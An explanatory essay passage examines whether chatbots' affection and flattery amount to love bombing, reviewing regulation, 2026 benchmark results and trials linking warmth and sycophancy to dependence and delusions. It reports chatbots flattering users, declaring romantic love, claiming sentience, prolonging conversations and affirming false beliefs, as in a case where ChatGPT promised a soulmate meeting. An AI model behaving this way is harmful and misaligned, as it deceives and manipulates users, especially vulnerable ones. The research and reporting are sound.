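Yet direction and insincerity don't always go together. Someone who opens Ani has chosen a fictional girlfriend and knows roughly what she is, so the direction is obvious and there is little deception. Someone who asks ChatGPT for an opinion on a business plan expects a real assessment, so flattery misleads them, although perhaps nobody at the company wanted that. The most worrying case would be a general assistant that a company knowingly tuned to feign attachment, but no public evidence shows that any company has done this.

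A third position asks what a company could foresee, which avoids questions about feelings and plans. English law on coercive control offers a model, because a prosecutor can succeed by showing that the suspect "ought to have known" the effect of the behaviour. The offence covers only personally connected people, not a company's product, but the standard would be easy to apply to companies. Krook argues that companies' extensive testing before launch shows they know the dangers of chatbots, which makes those dangers foreseeable. Since OpenAI's posts of 2025, any developer that trains a chatbot on users' ratings ought to know that this may make it flatter users.

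Foreseeability is the most useful of the three positions for deciding who should be held responsible for harm, because a company's test results are easier to obtain than evidence of its motives. It is less useful for deciding whether to call something love bombing. A film studio can foresee that a sad film will make audiences cry, but most people would want evidence of more than foresight before accusing the studio of manipulation.

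### How regulators treat the design

American regulators have mostly taken the third position. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reported that 42 state and territorial attorneys general sent a letter dated 9 December 2025 demanding that 13 companies reduce the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Replika, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*.

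The letter's definition of sycophantic output, quoted in MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*, repeats OpenAI's description of the April update almost word for word, including the phrase "in ways that were not intended". The attorneys general therefore objected to behaviour that OpenAI had not meant to produce. They also asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to commit to their demands by 16 January 2026. The letter creates no new offence, but the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) reported that it warns of liability under existing state laws and calls sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer people against their own interests.

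Two states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's (SB 243) in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours of continued use, and California requires one for users the company knows to be minors. Neither law prohibits a chatbot from declaring love to an adult who has just started using it. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed that part.

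Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can therefore break the rule without intending the harm, although the word "purposefully" leaves it open to argument whether the ban covers manipulation that is a by-product of training.

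Krook doubts that the Act will prevent harm from chatbots that reinforce a person's low mood over months, through conversations that each seem insignificant. He also considers disclosure a weak remedy, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is, and some evidence suggests that labels increase their trust. This criticism applies at least as strongly to the American laws, which rely heavily on disclosure.

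### What tests of 2026 models show

Newer models are less sycophantic on some tests, but the improvement is uneven. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 26 models for flattery, expressions of emotion, attempts to prolong a conversation and other behaviour that might encourage unhealthy attachment. The 969 opening messages were either real messages to ChatGPT or rewritten versions of real ones. Grok 3 did worst, showing the behaviour in 67.3% of checks. Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, did best, at 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28.6%, so the more capable models did not have the lowest rates. Giving a model more time to reason made no real difference.

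Across all 26 models, unsolicited flattery appeared in 54% of the checks for it. The rate in ordinary conversations may differ, because Huang and colleagues selected messages that had already drawn bad replies from older models.

Romantic behaviour varies even more. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took parts of conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply. The share of replies in its relationship category, which includes expressions of romantic interest, ranged from 7.1% for GPT-5.4 mini to 53.4% for a version of Grok 4.20, with the full GPT-5.4 at 11.1% and GPT-4o at 36.0%. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about six percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The original chatbot had often already been affectionate, so the figures are a better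 measure of how readily models continue a romance than of how readily they start one.

Models playing companions also behaved worse in longer conversations. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models companion characters and had another model play a user who pressed them towards a particular kind of harm, such as control or manipulation. The average rate of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. At seven turns, the rate was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model. Real rates are probably lower because the simulated user was trying to cause failures, but seven turns is a very short conversation for people who talk to a companion every day.

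A good score for a company's general model does not apply to its characters. Huang and colleagues tested Grok 4.7 as an ordinary assistant, without instructions like Ani's. Their rules also allow an informed adult to ask for role-play.

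## Does the affection cause dependence or delusions?

A chatbot's affection could harm people in at least three ways. It could keep them talking longer, make them emotionally dependent, or cause delusions they would not otherwise have had. Researchers can test the first two by randomly assigning people to warmer or colder chatbots. They cannot ethically try to cause delusions in volunteers, so the evidence on the third comes mostly from people who had already been harmed.

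### Longer use

The farewell experiment measured only the minutes after a goodbye, but a trial by MIT and OpenAI ran for 28 days. For that trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine conditions.

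In this trial, the engaging voice came closest to added affection. People used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The extra expressiveness added about half a minute a day. Using a voice instead of text added more, perhaps partly because listening takes longer than reading.

A chatbot's agreement also makes people want to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's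 actions as either justified or unjustified.

In both experiments, people who got the agreeable replies rated them 9% higher for quality and trusted the model 6% to 9% more. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the live conversations, however, the agreeable model left people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The version in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

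The word "dependence" in the title is too strong, because the experiments measured only a stated intention to return, recorded after a single session. The comparison chatbot was also harsher than an honest adviser would be, because it had instructions to find fault. But the first experiment was unusual and useful in varying the tone separately from the verdict. Some people read replies written like a close friend's, and others read the same content in a more machine-like style. The friendly tone made no difference to how people judged the dispute, and it reduced the extra willingness to return that came from agreement, so in this experiment the verdict did more than the warmth to make people want to return.

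### Dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that displaces other people or activities, or causes distress when interrupted. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, users of the engaging voice ended the month slightly less dependent than users of text, after the researchers allowed for time spent. This suggests that affection doesn't simply cause dependence. People assigned to personal conversations also ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, though slightly lonelier.

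A charming voice might create dependence by, for example, getting people to talk for longer, and the adjustment for time removes any such effect from the comparison. The voices' advantage also shrank among heavier users.

Press coverage of the trial has focused on another finding, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked more.

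*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of affection itself. The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the chatbot. The coldest was formal and avoided personal connection. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in the user's life.

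The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal matters, and others discussed government policy. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

| Outcome over the month, on a 0–100 scale | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
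|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Reliance on it between conversations | +2.7 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

The changes over time are more worrying than the averages. In the first conversation, the warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at parting, however, rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warmer versions. About 23% of all participants came to like their chatbot less while feeling sadder at leaving it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one more develops this pattern. For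 people who also talked about emotional matters, the figure is one in 11.

These effects are modest, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Feeling a bit sad about that is very different from being unable to stop. When the researchers offered a chance to say goodbye at the end, 44% of participants took it, at about the same rate in the warmer and colder groups. Because the schedule was fixed, the trial also can't show whether warmth would have led people to talk for hours.

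The amount of affection matters for the comparison with love bombing. People grew most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and they liked the warmest one less and grew less attached to it. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version with the strongest effect, so ordinary assistants may be closer to the risky level than a character who says on the first evening that she is madly in love.

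Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to attachment in the psychological sense. A review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none had shown true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the standard they used. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Addiction requires a loss of control, or use that crowds out the rest of life or continues despite harm. Kirk and colleagues measured something like separation distress, but a month of ten-minute chats could hardly establish all four parts of attachment.

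The review is a useful caution against using terms loosely, but it is weak evidence that dependence is rare. Its authors do not present their 12 studies as a complete set, and they had to reconstruct the selection after losing their original search records. Other research has found users who describe failed attempts to quit, distress when they could not get access, and a chatbot that dominated their thoughts. These match established criteria for behavioural addiction, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. The most common form in that research was escape into role-play, where the fictional world attracts users as much as affection does.

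In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for reliance that was compulsive or exclusive, or that weakened the user's own judgment. They found at least one of these signs in 63.2% of conversations, but visible harm to the user or their relationships in only 10.5%. Many people seem to rely on a companion in ways that look unhealthy without obvious harm, although a transcript would not show harm outside the chat.

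Some users also say companions help them. Dolan reports that in a survey of students who used Replika, 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt they had moderate to high social support from the chatbot. That survey had no comparison group, and trials have been less encouraging. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to text a fellow student, talk to a supportive AI companion or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness fell slightly across all conditions, but every participant had a chatbot, so the change of season could explain the drop equally well.

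Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth improved people's mood straight after a conversation but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. This counts against the idea that a warm chatbot quickly pulls ordinary users away from other people. Over longer periods, chatbot use and loneliness may affect each other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that a meta-analysis of 21 papers found each predicted the other.

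The experiments support a limited version of the claim that affection causes dependence. Moderate warmth makes people somewhat sadder to lose a chatbot and more eager to have another. No experiment has yet tracked people from that point to organising their lives around a chatbot.

### Delusions

A chatbot-linked delusion is a fixed false belief that arises or grows while someone is using a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot caused it. NPR reported that ChatGPT promised a soulmate to Micky Small, a screenwriter, and named places and times for the two to meet. Nobody appeared when Small went.

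Her case shows the first of the five features, since a promise of lifelong love is far out of proportion to anything ChatGPT could know about her. It shows the second, insincerity, only in the loose sense that the promise did not come true. As for the other three, there is no sign that anybody directed the promise, that ChatGPT cut her off from other people, or that it made its affection conditional. The love it promised was also supposed to come from somebody else. She went to the meetings because ChatGPT made a false statement about the world, which a chatbot could do without sounding affectionate.

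In *Delusions by design?* (2025), Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London collected 17 cases of delusions linked to chatbots from press reports. They found three themes. Some people believed they had discovered a hidden truth about reality, some believed the chatbot was conscious or divine, and some believed they shared a romantic bond with it. Journalists choose striking cases, so these reports can show what the delusions are about but not how common each kind is.

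The most detailed evidence comes from the conversations of people who reported harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some had answered a public survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and a few were referred by journalists. Where the model was known, most messages came from GPT-4o.

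The researchers wrote 28 labels for things that users and chatbots do, such as claiming to be sentient or expressing romantic interest. They then used a Gemini model to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it. In a sample of 560 checks, the model's results matched the majority of human readers 78% of the time. For the two labels that matter most here, chatbots' romantic messages and their claims to sentience, the results matched in 19 of 20 checks each.

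Averaged across users, 9.1% of the chatbot's messages expressed romantic interest and 21.2% claimed or implied that it was sentient. In 7.7%, the chatbot claimed to understand or support the user as nobody else did, which comes close to the fourth feature, separation from other people. Plain affirmation of the user was more common, at 65%. All 19 users expressed romantic interest at least once, and 15 did so five times or more.

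In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too (this compares odds, so the difference in probability is smaller) and 3.9 times more likely to claim sentience. This fits the mirroring that Chu and colleagues found in Reddit screenshots. But it doesn't show who started the romance, because messages in an ongoing love scene will contain more endearments than the average message in the logs, whoever spoke first.

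After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was also, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. Affection may have kept people talking, but it is just as possible that people who were already absorbed both talked for longer and turned romantic. The logs aren't enough to separate these explanations.

The link between romance and delusions is weaker than these figures suggest. Just after expressing romantic interest, users had about 0.4 times the usual odds of voicing a delusional belief. In the researchers' summaries, romantic attachment is a main theme for only three of the 19 users, whereas nine had developed pseudoscientific theories. One became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics while the chatbot compared them to geniuses. The harm in that case came from flattering a mistaken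 idea, without any declaration of love. Romance was central in other cases. One user grew attached to a character while writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play the part and fell in love after it wrote love letters.

Moore and colleagues kept only logs that contained signs of delusions, so their logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbots lead to delusions. Barker could work out how few people joined after a Moonie workshop because she had counted everyone who attended. Nobody has made a similar count of people who receive a chatbot's affection, so there is no way to tell what share of them come to harm or whether that share is higher than among other people.

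### How a belief might grow

Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues propose a mechanism in *Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. It is a loop:

1. A user raises a suspicion or an unusual idea, perhaps tentatively.
2. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, supports the idea or develops it.
3. The user treats the reply as confirmation from somebody else and returns with more conviction.
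4. The chatbot adapts to what is already in the conversation, so its next reply starts from the stronger version of the belief.
5. If the user is isolated, nobody interrupts, and the exchange repeats.

Dohnány and colleagues argue that people with mental illness face more risk, because they may update their beliefs differently, find it harder to test them against reality and have fewer people around them. Affection isn't necessary at any step, but it could matter at the third, by making the chatbot seem credible, and at the fifth, by giving the user less reason to ask anyone else.

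They also simulated the loop, which can show that two parties who each adjust to the other may end up with a much stronger belief than either began with, but not how often this happens to people, who get bored, sleep, and have relatives who challenge their beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can be drawn into a false belief. This suggests that a user doesn't have to be vulnerable for it to happen. However, the cause in that model is the chatbot's agreement, and affection plays no part.

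In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants who used the warmer chatbots for a month were about five points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. Most still did not believe it, and a small shift on a questionnaire is not a delusion. But the result suggests that affectionate behaviour can shift one of the beliefs that recur in the logs, even when nobody argues for that belief.

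Clinical evidence mostly concerns people who were already ill. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) is based on a search of case notes from a large Danish psychiatric service. According to Moore and colleagues, the search found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful part. Clinical notes are better evidence than press reports, because the patients did not come forward to complain about chatbots and a professional had assessed them. The number could be too low, since clinicians do not always ask about chatbots or write down the answer. It could also overstate the harm, because someone whose psychosis is returning may talk to a chatbot all night as a result of the illness.

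In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) suggest that intensive use acts on an existing vulnerability and, in rare cases, contributes to psychotic symptoms. Their viewpoint article offers no new data, but their explanation fits the Danish records better than the idea that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. At least one published report, by Pierre and colleagues (2025), describes a new psychosis associated with a chatbot. But so many people use chatbots that some first episodes will begin during a conversation by chance.

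The third claim, about people who would otherwise have stayed well, therefore has no direct support. It could still be true of a small number of people, too few to detect easily with the methods used so far. The effect of affection is even harder to isolate because, as Ibrahim and colleagues showed, training a model to be warm also makes it more likely to agree with mistakes. A better study would follow a large group of users from before their first conversation, record their psychiatric history and compare warm chatbots that contradict false beliefs with cool ones that accept them.
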